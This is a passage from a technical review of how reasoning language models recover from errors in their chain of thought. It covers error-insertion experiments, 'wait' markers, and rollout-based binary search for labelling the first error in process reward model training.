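Human coding of a much smaller sample also suggests that the model dropped a fair share of the harmless errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 traces and found 24 that contained an error but reached the right answer. In eight of these, the model had repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch. The coders disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, so the count of eight could easily have been different.

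### The number of crossings and the single decisive error

For whole answers, the counts suggest that most traces have few changes of state. A model that gives a wrong first answer to a hard problem will probably give the same answer at the end. When it does, the error behind that answer comes before the first candidate answer, so a checker can ignore the rest of the trace. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, that excludes about 23% of the tokens. This shortens the search by less than one test on average, but it prevents later errors and repairs from misleading the search.

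The remaining text may contain several crossings. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found about four clusters of moderate backtracks in an average wrong trace for the 2024 problems and about three for the 2025 problems. If each cluster repaired one error, a wrong trace would have four or five crossings. If the breaks and repairs were also spread evenly, a binary search would reach the unrepaired error only 20% to 25% of the time.

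The real odds are probably better, because many clusters in wrong traces must end without a repair. Lee and colleagues also describe local corrections as coming within a few steps of the error, so few of the corrected errors should divert a search. However, none of these studies measured how long errors typically last before the model repairs them.

It is also doubtful that a wrong trace has just one decisive error. In *Reasoning Jury*, the jurors found an average of 2.31 fatal defects in Nemotron 3 Super's wrong AIME 2026 traces, compared with 0.17 in traces with right answers. They found 4.86 defects of any kind per wrong trace, about a tenth as many as the errors Jiang and colleagues counted in a first solution. The models and problems differ, but such a large gap suggests that the studies count errors in very different ways. Some of the fatal defects may have the same cause, so correcting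 one error could remove several.

When two fatal errors are independent, correcting only one still leaves the answer wrong. Suppose a model counts 32 multiples of 3 instead of 33, and 7 multiples of 15 instead of 6. It answers 32 + 20 − 7 = 45. Correcting either count alone gives 46, and correcting both gives the right answer, 47. A binary search would return the 32, but a model that redid the work with only that count corrected would still answer 46.

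## Experiments that insert errors into a trace

Some researchers write an error into a trace themselves, so they know which step is wrong and only have to check whether the model still reaches the right answer. This avoids the problem of finding errors in undisturbed traces, where counts vary widely.

### How the experiments work

In the six-step trace about multiples of 3 and 5, a researcher could keep the correct counts of 33 and 20, add the step "There are 7 multiples of 15" and delete the rest. The model then continues from this text as though it had written it. If it answers 47, it has recovered from the inserted error, but if it answers 46, the error was decisive. Because a model's output is partly random, researchers usually sample several continuations from the same point.

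A recovery rate means little without a comparison. A model that restarts halfway through a correct trace will sometimes finish it wrongly even when nobody has inserted an error. The cost of the error is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{cost} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{correct step inserted}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{wrong step inserted}).$$

A recovery also doesn't prove that the model repaired the inserted error, because the model may never have used that error. Researchers can seldom run these tests on closed models, because developers rarely let outsiders write into the reasoning.

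### One wrong step in a correct trace

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran the largest of these experiments in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each model's own correct trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each point they tried seven changes separately and sampled eight continuations per change, about 2.9 million in all.

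Two of the changes were meant to be harmless: a correct next step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. Two added noise: random characters, and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three could mislead the model: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

Most models nearly always recovered from a wrong step in a mathematics problem. The table gives average recovery rates for six of the nine models, grouped by how far into the trace the wrong step came.

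| Model | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.6% | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.7% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 93.8% | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The larger models also stayed accurate after repeated errors. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, separated by one paragraph of the model's own reasoning. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

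Some of these recoveries may not have required any repair. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the steps that were meant to be wrong, but the example the researchers print is correct. The problem concerns a two-digit number that, with a 5 written in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times itself. In the supposedly wrong step, the new number is 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original, both of which are true. The main result probably still holds, because the researchers' example of a false fact is false, and models recovered from false facts about as often as from wrong steps.

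Recovery made the traces somewhat longer. In the models other than Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 9% to 32%, or 16% on average, not counting the inserted text. A correct step from another model lengthened it by about 6%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote traces about five times as long as its originals after either kind of step, so the error can't have been the cause. The Wikipedia paragraph added much more length than a wrong step, over 50% in every model.

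In another test, one model continued a trace begun by another. The researchers made their change 30% of the way through and counted a problem as solved if at least five of the eight continuations were right. QwQ-32B solved 97% to 99% of the problems, whichever model had written the opening. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 65% to 68%, and did barely better with QwQ-32B's opening than with its own. Whether an error is harmless thus depends much more on the model that continues the trace than on the one that started it.

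### A complete wrong solution

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted far more than a single step, and the models recovered much less well. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who labelled steps after the first error.) Their paper, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each model's reasoning began with text it hadn't written, which was either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question.

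Accuracy fell with all four kinds of text, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and complete solutions to altered questions, where accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points but reached at most about half its normal level. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

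The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | von Recum and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted error | one wrong step | a whole solution with a wrong answer |
| Text before it | the model's own correct reasoning | none |
| Author of the error | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model |
| Problems | solved by all nine models | failed by the small model at least once in five attempts |

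The choice of problems explains some of the gap. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had solved, so each model could redo any step. But the models in the other experiment normally scored above 70% on average, so harder problems can't explain losses this large.

Switching models partway through a trace doesn't seem to be the main reason either, at least when both are reasoning models. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems when it continued the small model's trace and 99.3% when it continued its own.

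The amount of sound reasoning around the error probably matters most. A model can compare one wrong step with earlier results in the derivation it is still working on, but after a complete wrong solution, nearly everything in the context except the question agrees with the error. The wrong solution also provides a candidate answer, which models seldom change even in undisturbed traces.

One result for EXAONE-Deep-32B supports this explanation. When the opening of some unrelated reasoning interrupted its trace 10% of the way through, the model recovered 48.7% of the time. When the interruption came at 90%, the model had much more of its own work to return to, and it recovered 80.4% of the time. The inserted text was of the same kind in both cases, so the difference comes from how much of the trace the model had already written.

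Larger models weren't always better at returning to the question. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant solution, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yet the large models could recognise irrelevant text almost perfectly when asked separately. So a checker can't assume that a model will drop a bad line of reasoning just because the model can identify it as irrelevant when asked.

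### Whose text the error is in

The models in both experiments had learned to write long traces. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and Llama 3.1 405B then inserted a mistake, for example by moving a decimal point, swapping multiplication for division, or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The model then finished the solution. In a second version, all the models continued the same set of openings, written by another model.

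These are the results on GSM8K, the grade-school problems:

| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

QwQ 32B Preview was the only model for which the opening's author made a large difference. Silver and colleagues found that it used its usual self-checking style only if the opening was already in that style. This may be why the later QwQ-32B did not show this problem in the swap test, where reasoning models had written all the openings.

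The ordinary models kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on harder problems. Qwen2.5 72B kept 44% of it on GSM8K and 63% on the harder MATH-500. One possible reason is that 100 tokens make up a smaller part of a long solution, so the model has more of the solution left in which to detect the mistake.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether ordinary models fail to correct an error because they can't recognise it. He placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished response or in the user's message. He used 286 trivial questions (such as what 1 + 1 is), 1,313 grade-school problems with an error in the reasoning, and 448 competition problems with wrong solutions that a language model had produced. The table gives average accuracy for 14 models without extended reasoning.

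| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's response | The same, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade school | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Competition | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the shortfall a blind spot and defines it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the response}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

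On the grade-school averages, this is $1 - 18.3/88.1$, or about 79%. Across all models and problem sets, the average was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

The blind spot was small or absent in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 90.8% over the three sets, compared with 57.8% for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was built on. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 reached 91.8%, so most of its failures evidently came from not starting corrections it was able to make. However, "Wait" always followed a real error in this test, so the result doesn't show what the word does after a correct step.

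### Whether early errors do more damage

If early errors are usually the decisive ones, a checker could begin searching near the start of the trace. The best-known argument that early errors are decisive is in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines the "first step" as everything a model writes before its first "Alternatively", often more than a thousand tokens. Liao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer straight after this step, then compared that answer with the one it gave at the end of the full trace. When the early answer was wrong, final accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower than when it was right. The gap persisted among both easier and harder questions, though differences in difficulty within each group could explain part of it.

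They then inserted errors. To make the altered first step, they took the model's final summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 94.8% of the time when the trace began with the correct version and 28.5% of the time when it began with the altered one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The altered text is a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, so the drop resembles what Yang and colleagues found and is weak evidence of how a small error in an opening step affects accuracy.

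Flawed first steps taken from real model output did less harm. Liao and colleagues collected 53 competition questions, each paired with such a step, and excluded any step from which either of two models had recovered. Most of the eight models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they saw the question alone, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower.

The researchers did not insert the same error later in the trace in any of these tests, so the results show that an error at the start can do harm, but not that it does more harm there than elsewhere. *ASCoT* (2025), which proposes a self-correction method, reports that late errors are more likely than early ones to lead to a wrong answer.

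The experiment by von Recum and colleagues is better suited to settling this because they made the same kinds of change at five points. Their recovery rates look like evidence that early errors are worse. But the rates after a correct step by another model rise along the trace in the same way, as the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show:

| Position in the trace | After a correct step | After a wrong step | Cost of the error |
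|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 3.5 points |
| 30% | 88.7% | 85.1% | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 90.6% | 87.9% | 2.7 points |
| 70% | 92.7% | 89.9% | 2.8 points |
| 90% | 96.2% | 93.3% | 2.9 points |

The model fails more often after an early change mainly because it has more of the problem left to solve, and so more chances to make new mistakes. The error itself raises the failure rate by about three points wherever it appears in the trace. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B the effect did shrink, from 1.6 points for an error 10% of the way through the trace to 0.2 points at 90%, but both figures are small.

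Some changes did more harm when they came late in the trace. QwQ-32B recovered from an inserted Wikipedia paragraph 84.7% of the time when it appeared 10% of the way through the trace, and 76.5% of the time when it appeared 90% of the way through.

The effect of an error's position probably depends on what the rest of the trace does. A late error can do little damage if the model has already found the answer and is checking it. But in a short solution where the last line calculates the answer, an error there directly affects the answer. A search that favours the same end of every trace would therefore be wrong for some traces.

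### Inserted errors and the model's own

Silver and colleagues worry that the errors inserted in their experiment may be easier for a model to notice than errors it makes itself. In one of their examples, the problem gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, but the altered opening uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculates with 1.5, then checks it against the problem and corrects it.

Even when nothing in the question reveals the error, a model is probably more likely to catch an inserted error than one it made itself. If a model can count the multiples of 15 correctly and someone changes its 6 to a 7, it will probably get 6 when it checks. But if it wrote 7 because it misjudged where the multiples end, it may well make the same mistake again.

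A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model gets easy steps right 99% of the time and hard steps right 60% of the time, half the steps are easy and half are hard, and each check is a fresh attempt at the step. Errors inserted at random fall equally often on easy and hard steps, so a check corrects about 80% of them. About 98% of the model's own errors fall on hard steps, so a check corrects only about 61% of them. The gap could be larger in practice, because a second attempt often repeats the first mistake.

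Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a gap of this kind when they tried to teach self-correction. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. Training on this mix raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 percentage points compared with training on correct solutions alone. Sudoku accuracy rose by about 10 points for two models and did not improve for the third.

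The models had learned to notice the inserted errors. They were much worse with errors that came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions:

| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |

The inserted errors included realistic ones. For multiplication, the researchers took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial ones at each of the same points. In more than 95% of cases, at least one artificial error matched the natural one exactly. The models had therefore seen the kinds of mistake they make during training, but they still missed those mistakes at the steps where they were prone to make them.

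The Qwen model did not always correct the errors it detected. In multiplication, it detected 78% of the natural errors and corrected 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied natural errors from the start. Four ordinary models of 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated after every step how confident they were that the solution was still on track. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the first error in each trace. On a separate set of 100 flawed solutions, it chose the same step as the human label 85% of the time.

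The models' stated confidence hardly changed when they made errors. At the first error it averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. It fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in at most 1.6% for the others. A checker using these scores to find the first error would do little better than chance.

Theron then cut failed traces just after the first error and let the models continue. They reached the right answer 3.0% to 21.4% of the time. Three of the four models also appear in *Self-Correction Bench*, which allows a rough comparison with inserted errors:

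| Model | Recovery from inserted errors, grade-school problems | Recovery from its own first errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 13.4% |
| Phi-4 | 7.6% | 3.0% |

The inserted errors aren't consistently easier to recover from here. But the two sets of problems differ, and Theron kept only problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others. Tsui also counted empty responses as failures, and Llama 3.1 8B gave many. The comparison mostly shows that ordinary models recover poorly from either kind of error.

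Reasoning models may correct inserted errors much more often than their own. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B truly corrected only about two thirds of its own early errors, even with a warning. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step, models of 7 and 8 billion parameters recovered without any warning in more than 90% of cases. The two experiments used different problems and measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction matches the prediction from the calculation above.

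Brief errors rarely mislead a binary search for the decisive error. Errors inserted into a reasoning model's trace tend to be brief because the model usually reacts to them immediately. If the model's own errors last longer, tests with inserted errors will overstate the search's reliability.

### Why "wait" is a poor guide to an error

Models often express doubt after an inserted error. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an insertion suggested that something earlier was wrong or irrelevant. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after noise and misleading text, rose less after a correct step by another model, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Traces that reached a correct answer contained slightly more doubt than those that failed.

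Paraphrasing, by contrast, removed most of the hedging, leaving doubt in 6.8% of the rewritten sentences. The models continued in the same assertive style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their own sentences. Accuracy also fell more consistently than after any other change. This suggests that doubt helps models recover, although a judge model found that 7% of the paraphrases in mathematics and 8% of those in logic had changed the reasoning.

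Checking for an error just before each "wait" is impractical because correct traces also express doubt. At the normal rate of 0.153, a correct trace of 200 sentences would contain about 30 expressions of doubt. The true number may be lower, because the judge also flagged 12% of the sentences in a test set that people considered free of doubt. If it made that mistake equally often in real traces, only about 4% of sentences would express doubt, but a checker would still have to examine about eight places in a 200-sentence trace that reached the right answer.

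Models also write "wait" right after correct steps. In the problem about the two-digit number, another model had correctly written the new number as 500 plus the original. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and went on. Since the step was right, it may have been reacting partly to unfamiliar wording.

A model can also reconsider its work without finding the real problem. Yang and colleagues read 30 traces in which their 70-billion-parameter model failed after they inserted the start of an irrelevant solution. In 29 of them the model paused at least once to reconsider, but it rechecked details of the irrelevant solution and didn't detect that it was answering the wrong question. A search that used these pauses to locate the decisive error would look well after the point where the trace went wrong.

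Some repairs have no such marker. Tsui looked at the first word reasoning models wrote when they corrected an error. On the competition problems, QwQ-32B began with "Wait" 77% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 most often began with "But" and Qwen3-14B with "Therefore". He also counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" at the start of sentences in two large collections of training responses written by reasoning models. The median response had 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other. Models trained on such text learn to write these words often, whether or not they have made a mistake.

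Making a model doubt a correct step can even create an error. Theron replaced the stated confidence with 10% or 95%, both after first errors and at matching points in correct solutions. In Llama 3.1 8B, low confidence raised the success rate after an error by 10.2 percentage points and lowered it after a correct step by 13.0. If a fraction $\pi$ of the flagged steps are really wrong, flagging helps on balance only when

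$$\pi > \frac{13.0}{10.2 + 13.0} \approx 0.56.$$

Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reconsider a suspect step found by binary search would spoil more solutions than it fixed unless the search picked a step that was actually wrong more than 56% of the time. The threshold was 36% for Qwen2.5-7B and 67% for Mistral-7B.

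## Using repeated continuations to test a prefix

In the experiments with inserted errors, researchers cut a trace at a known error and let a model finish it. The same procedure can test a prefix whose errors nobody has marked. A model writes several continuations, called rollouts, from the cut, and a program compares their final answers with the correct one. Binary search needs a test that takes little effort, and this one doesn't require anyone to read the prefix. But it measures whether the model can still reach the correct answer from that point, and a model that corrects mistakes can do so even from a prefix that contains an error.

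### A binary search built on rollouts

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used rollouts to label training data without human annotators. Their method, OmegaPRM, takes a solution of $M$ steps with a wrong final answer. A model called the completer writes $k$ rollouts from the middle step, $m$, which gives a success rate:

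$$c_m = \frac{\text{rollouts from step } m \text{ that reach the right answer}}{k}.$$

If $c_m > 0$, the prefix counts as correct and the search continues in the later half. If $c_m = 0$, the search continues in the earlier half. The halving continues until one step remains, and that step is labeled the first error.

In their example, a quarter of the rollouts from step 4 succeed, so the search moves to a later step. Half of the rollouts from step 6 succeed, and none from step 7 do. The search returns step 7 after three tests.

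Testing every step of an $M$-step solution with $k$ rollouts each would take $kM$ rollouts, whereas binary search takes on the order of $k \log M$. With eight rollouts per test, a 1,000-step solution would take about 80 rollouts instead of 8,000. Luo and colleagues also kept the rollouts and searched the failed ones in the same way. They preferred those that began from a prefix with a high success rate, since the model should have been able to avoid the mistakes in them. This produced more than 1.5 million labels, which they used to train a scorer. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when they used the scorer to weight the votes among several solutions.

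The paper states that the search assumes "no false positives or negatives". A false positive is a broken prefix from which some rollout succeeds, and a false negative is a sound prefix from which every rollout fails. The method dates from June 2024, three months before OpenAI announced o1, and the solutions were short answers to school and competition problems. One right answer is good evidence of a sound prefix if the model rarely corrects itself, but it is much weaker evidence for a reasoning model, which may have recovered from an error in the prefix.

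### How a recovery hides an error

Suppose the completer recovers from an error in a fraction $r$ of its rollouts. The broken prefix passes the test if at least one of the $k$ rollouts recovers, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1 - r)^k.$$

| Recovery rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | nearly 100% |

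If one correct rollout is enough to pass a prefix, a completer that recovers from errors only 30% of the time will pass a broken prefix 94% of the time with eight rollouts. Taking more rollouts usually makes a noisy test more reliable, but here it raises the rate at which broken prefixes pass.

Suppose a 16-step trace has an error at step 3 that the model never repairs, and sound prefixes always pass. The completer recovers in 30% of rollouts from each of steps 3 to 10 and in none from step 11 onwards, because by then too much of the text depends on the error. The search first tests step 8, which probably passes, so it discards the half that contains the error. Step 12 then fails, step 10 probably passes and step 11 fails. The search returns step 11 about 89% of the time.

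The search returns step 3 only if the prefixes ending at steps 8, 4 and 3 all fail, which happens about once in 5,000 searches. Even with a recovery rate of 5%, it happens only 29% of the time. Step 11 itself may follow correctly from the steps before it. The search ends between a prefix that passes and one that fails, as the crossing guarantee says it will, but that boundary marks where this completer stopped recovering.

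Using fewer rollouts would pass fewer broken prefixes but also fail more sound ones. On a hard problem, a completer might succeed in only 10% of rollouts from a sound prefix, in which case all eight would fail 43% of the time. A broken prefix from which the completer recovers 10% of the time would produce the same results, so no number of rollouts can distinguish the two prefixes if the only evidence is how often the final answer is right.

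### What a stronger completer changes

A stronger completer is less likely to fail on a correct prefix, but it also recovers from more prefixes that contain an error, so it tends to place the error later. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found both effects when they ran four completers on the solutions in *ProcessBench*, with eight rollouts per step, and compared the results with the human labels. They also had each completer answer every question 16 times from scratch and called its success rate its self-confidence.

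On questions that a completer rarely solved, it often placed the error too early. On questions it solved at least three quarters of the time, it usually came close, and its misses tended to be too late. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's late placements were concentrated on questions it could already solve, while those of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were spread more evenly. Short delays were more common than long ones, but the solutions were so short that they left little room for long delays.

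Training can move the decisive point even when the trace stays the same. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took rare wrong traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems it nearly always solved. They cut each trace at nine places, from 10% to 90% of its length, and measured how often the model solved the problem from each cut. This success rate tended to fall towards zero along the trace, though not always steadily. They then trained the model to continue from prefixes where it succeeded about half the time.

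After this training, accuracy fell more slowly as the model received more of a wrong trace. A rollout search on the same trace would therefore tend to return a later step for the trained model than for the original. The trained model also gained less from correct openings and departed from them more often, so some correct prefixes might score lower in the test.

The point where recovery stops can still be more useful to know. A developer who wants to rescue a failing attempt needs to know how much of it to discard, and an error that the model will probably correct may not be worth going back for. The completer should then be the model that will continue the attempt, because recovery in the model-swap test depended mostly on which model did the continuing. Even so, the last prefix that passes is often a poor place to restart. In the 16-step example, restarting after step 10 succeeds 30% of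 the time, while restarting after step 2 might succeed 80% of the time but requires writing eight more steps. The point where recovery stops is of little use to someone checking a proof, because the proof is invalid from step 3.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Yang and colleagues, who devised the propagation and cessation rules, tested how much rollout labels depend on which model writes the continuations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same long solutions, then used each model to label the steps of 1,000 solutions with the any-success rule. The two models gave the same label to only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions.

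Part of the disagreement is probably sampling noise. If a completer succeeds 10% of the time from some step, two separate sets of eight rollouts from that completer give different labels 49% of the time. Whatever the cause, one of the two labels must be wrong wherever they differ, so the two models' average error rate is at least 10.5%. A search over a 26-step solution, about the average length of the 2024 AIME solutions in the data, needs up to five labels. If each label had that minimum error rate and mistakes were independent, all five would be correct about 57% of the time.

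They also compared rollout labels with labels from o1, which judged the steps directly. They trained one scorer on each kind of label, using the same solutions with nearly a million steps in all. Each scorer then picked the best of 64 attempts at 500 mathematics problems:

| Model that wrote the attempts | Scorer trained on rollout labels | Scorer trained on o1's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 78.6% |
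| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 51.8% |

Because the Qwen model had also written the rollouts, the larger gain on Llama's attempts fits the idea that rollout labels depend partly on the completer's ability. But o1 was far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter completer, so the comparison doesn't show that judging is better than sampling when the same model does both. It also tests choosing solutions rather than finding errors.

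Rollouts also took a lot of computation. Labelling every step took about 23,040 hours of A100 processor time, or about 83 seconds per step. Binary search would have cut the number of tests on a 26-step solution to about a fifth.

Jia and colleagues tested error-finding itself by training several kinds of scorer on two base models and evaluating them on *ProcessBench*. The table gives average F1.

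| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (rollouts at every step) | 27.8 | 21.8 |
| OmegaPRM (binary search) | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| SCAN (rollouts with noise reduction) | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| Jia and colleagues (final answers only) | 40.2 | 37.6 |

OmegaPRM skips most of the steps but did slightly better here than the method that labels every step. It also trains on success rates instead of yes-or-no labels, which may account for the difference. Both scores are low, even though the solutions are short. The 7-billion-parameter OmegaPRM scorer reached 44.8 on grade-school problems but 18.4 on the hardest set.

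The scorer's training objective can be a weakness as well as the labels. PQM, another method in the comparison, also depends on an estimated first error but trains the scorer to rank steps against one another. It scored 38.1 on the larger base model, close to Jia and colleagues' own method.

### Discounting rollouts that make a correction

One remedy is to count a rollout as a failure for step $t$ if it succeeded by correcting that step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* identifies these rollouts with the judge model that looks for later corrections, and counts them as failures before applying the any-success rule.

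The researchers compared the resulting labels with human ones from PRM800K. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both completer and judge, F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. Plain rollout labels from the 32-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.549, hardly better than those from the 7-billion-parameter version, so a larger completer alone did not solve the problem.

Relabelling also improved the scorers, raising their average F1 on *ProcessBench* from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with corrected ones. The researchers then replaced any label that differed from the scorer's prediction by more than a set amount with that prediction, and began training again. This raised F1 to 57.4. They justify the revision by saying that little noise remained after relabelling. But for the completer and judge that produced their training data, the corrected labels matched human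 ones only 69.3% of the time, so the method evidently works with more noise than they assumed.

The rule as stated would not fix a binary search, because the judge only checks whether a rollout corrects step $t$, the last step of the prefix. In the 16-step example, a rollout from step 8 that fixes the error at step 3 does not correct step 8, so it still counts as a success and the search still moves past the error. A binary search would need a judge that checks for corrections to any step in the prefix. That judge would have to read the prefix, which would remove much of the advantage of using rollouts. It would also miss rollouts that correct the error or abandon the faulty approach without mentioning it.

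Ding and colleagues avoid reading anything and adjust for the completer's ability instead. They divide the success rate at each step by the completer's self-confidence on the question:

$$\hat{c}_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{\text{self-confidence}},\ 1\right).$$

Suppose a strong completer solves a question 80% of the time from scratch and 24% of the time after an error, while a weaker one solves it 40% and 12% of the time. Dividing the second rate by the first gives both an adjusted score of 0.3, so their labels agree. The adjustment works if the success rate after an error rises in proportion to the success rate from scratch. If the strong completer still solves the question 80% of the time after the error, its adjusted score is 1 and its labels don't show the error.

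Only steps up to two before the first step with no successful rollouts get the adjusted score as their label. Earlier steps get a 1. In a case where the true error is at step 3 and the rollouts first all fail at step 5, step 3 gets a more accurate label of 0.3 instead of 1. In the 16-step example, the rollouts first all fail at step 11, so step 3 would still get a 1.

Ding and colleagues report an F1 of 59.1 on *ProcessBench*, up from 19.9. Jia and colleagues list the same 19.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when it reads solutions and looks for errors, so the figure is probably not a baseline for ordinary rollout training. The 29.1 in Jia and colleagues' comparison is also far below 59.1. Jia and colleagues used the existing Math-Shepherd data for their own scorer and may have done so for SCAN too, whereas Ding and colleagues generated new data and kept only questions on which the completer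 was reliable. That selection may account for much of the result.

### Asking for more than one success

A checker could instead require a minimum success rate. Suppose a completer succeeds in 80% of rollouts from sound prefixes and 30% from broken ones, and a prefix passes only if at least half of its rollouts succeed. With eight rollouts, sound prefixes pass 99% of the time and broken ones pass 19% of the time, whereas broken ones would pass 94% of the time under the any-success rule. With 32 rollouts, broken prefixes pass about 1% of the time, so extra rollouts help under the minimum-rate rule.

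The right threshold depends on the problem. If the completer solves a harder problem only 30% of the time when given no prefix, nearly every sound prefix would fail the same test. A checker could set the threshold relative to that starting rate, but the success rate can still fall and rise along the trace, as Bachmann and colleagues found even in traces that ended correctly.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define a quantity that cannot rise again. If $V_t$ is the chance of success from step $t$, they take the best value at that step or any later one in the trace:

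$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}.$$

Recovery is lost at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or lower. A dip followed by a recovery does not count, because the later value keeps $V_t^*$ high throughout the dip.

A binary search can therefore safely discard steps in only one direction. If the success rate at step 8 is above 0.1, then $V_t^*$ is above 0.1 at every step up to 8, and a checker can discard them all. If the rate at step 8 is below 0.1, the trace may still recover at step 12, so the checker cannot discard the later half without testing it. Such recoveries do occur in their data, where a prefix from which no rollout succeeded could precede one with a rate above the threshold.

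They applied the definition to wrong traces from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems. In the largest group of failures, the best rate was at or below 0.1 from the question onwards. In a smaller group, it stayed above 0.1 to the end, so another attempt from the last prefix might have succeeded. In the remaining traces, it fell to 0.1 or below at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. Nobody had marked the first errors in these traces, so the figures don't show how long after an error this happened.

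In most of the traces that lost the ability to recover partway through, the best reachable rate was already low just before the critical step. That step typically removed a small remaining chance of recovery, and any larger loss had come earlier. Searching for the point where recovery ends can therefore identify a step well after the one that caused most of the loss.

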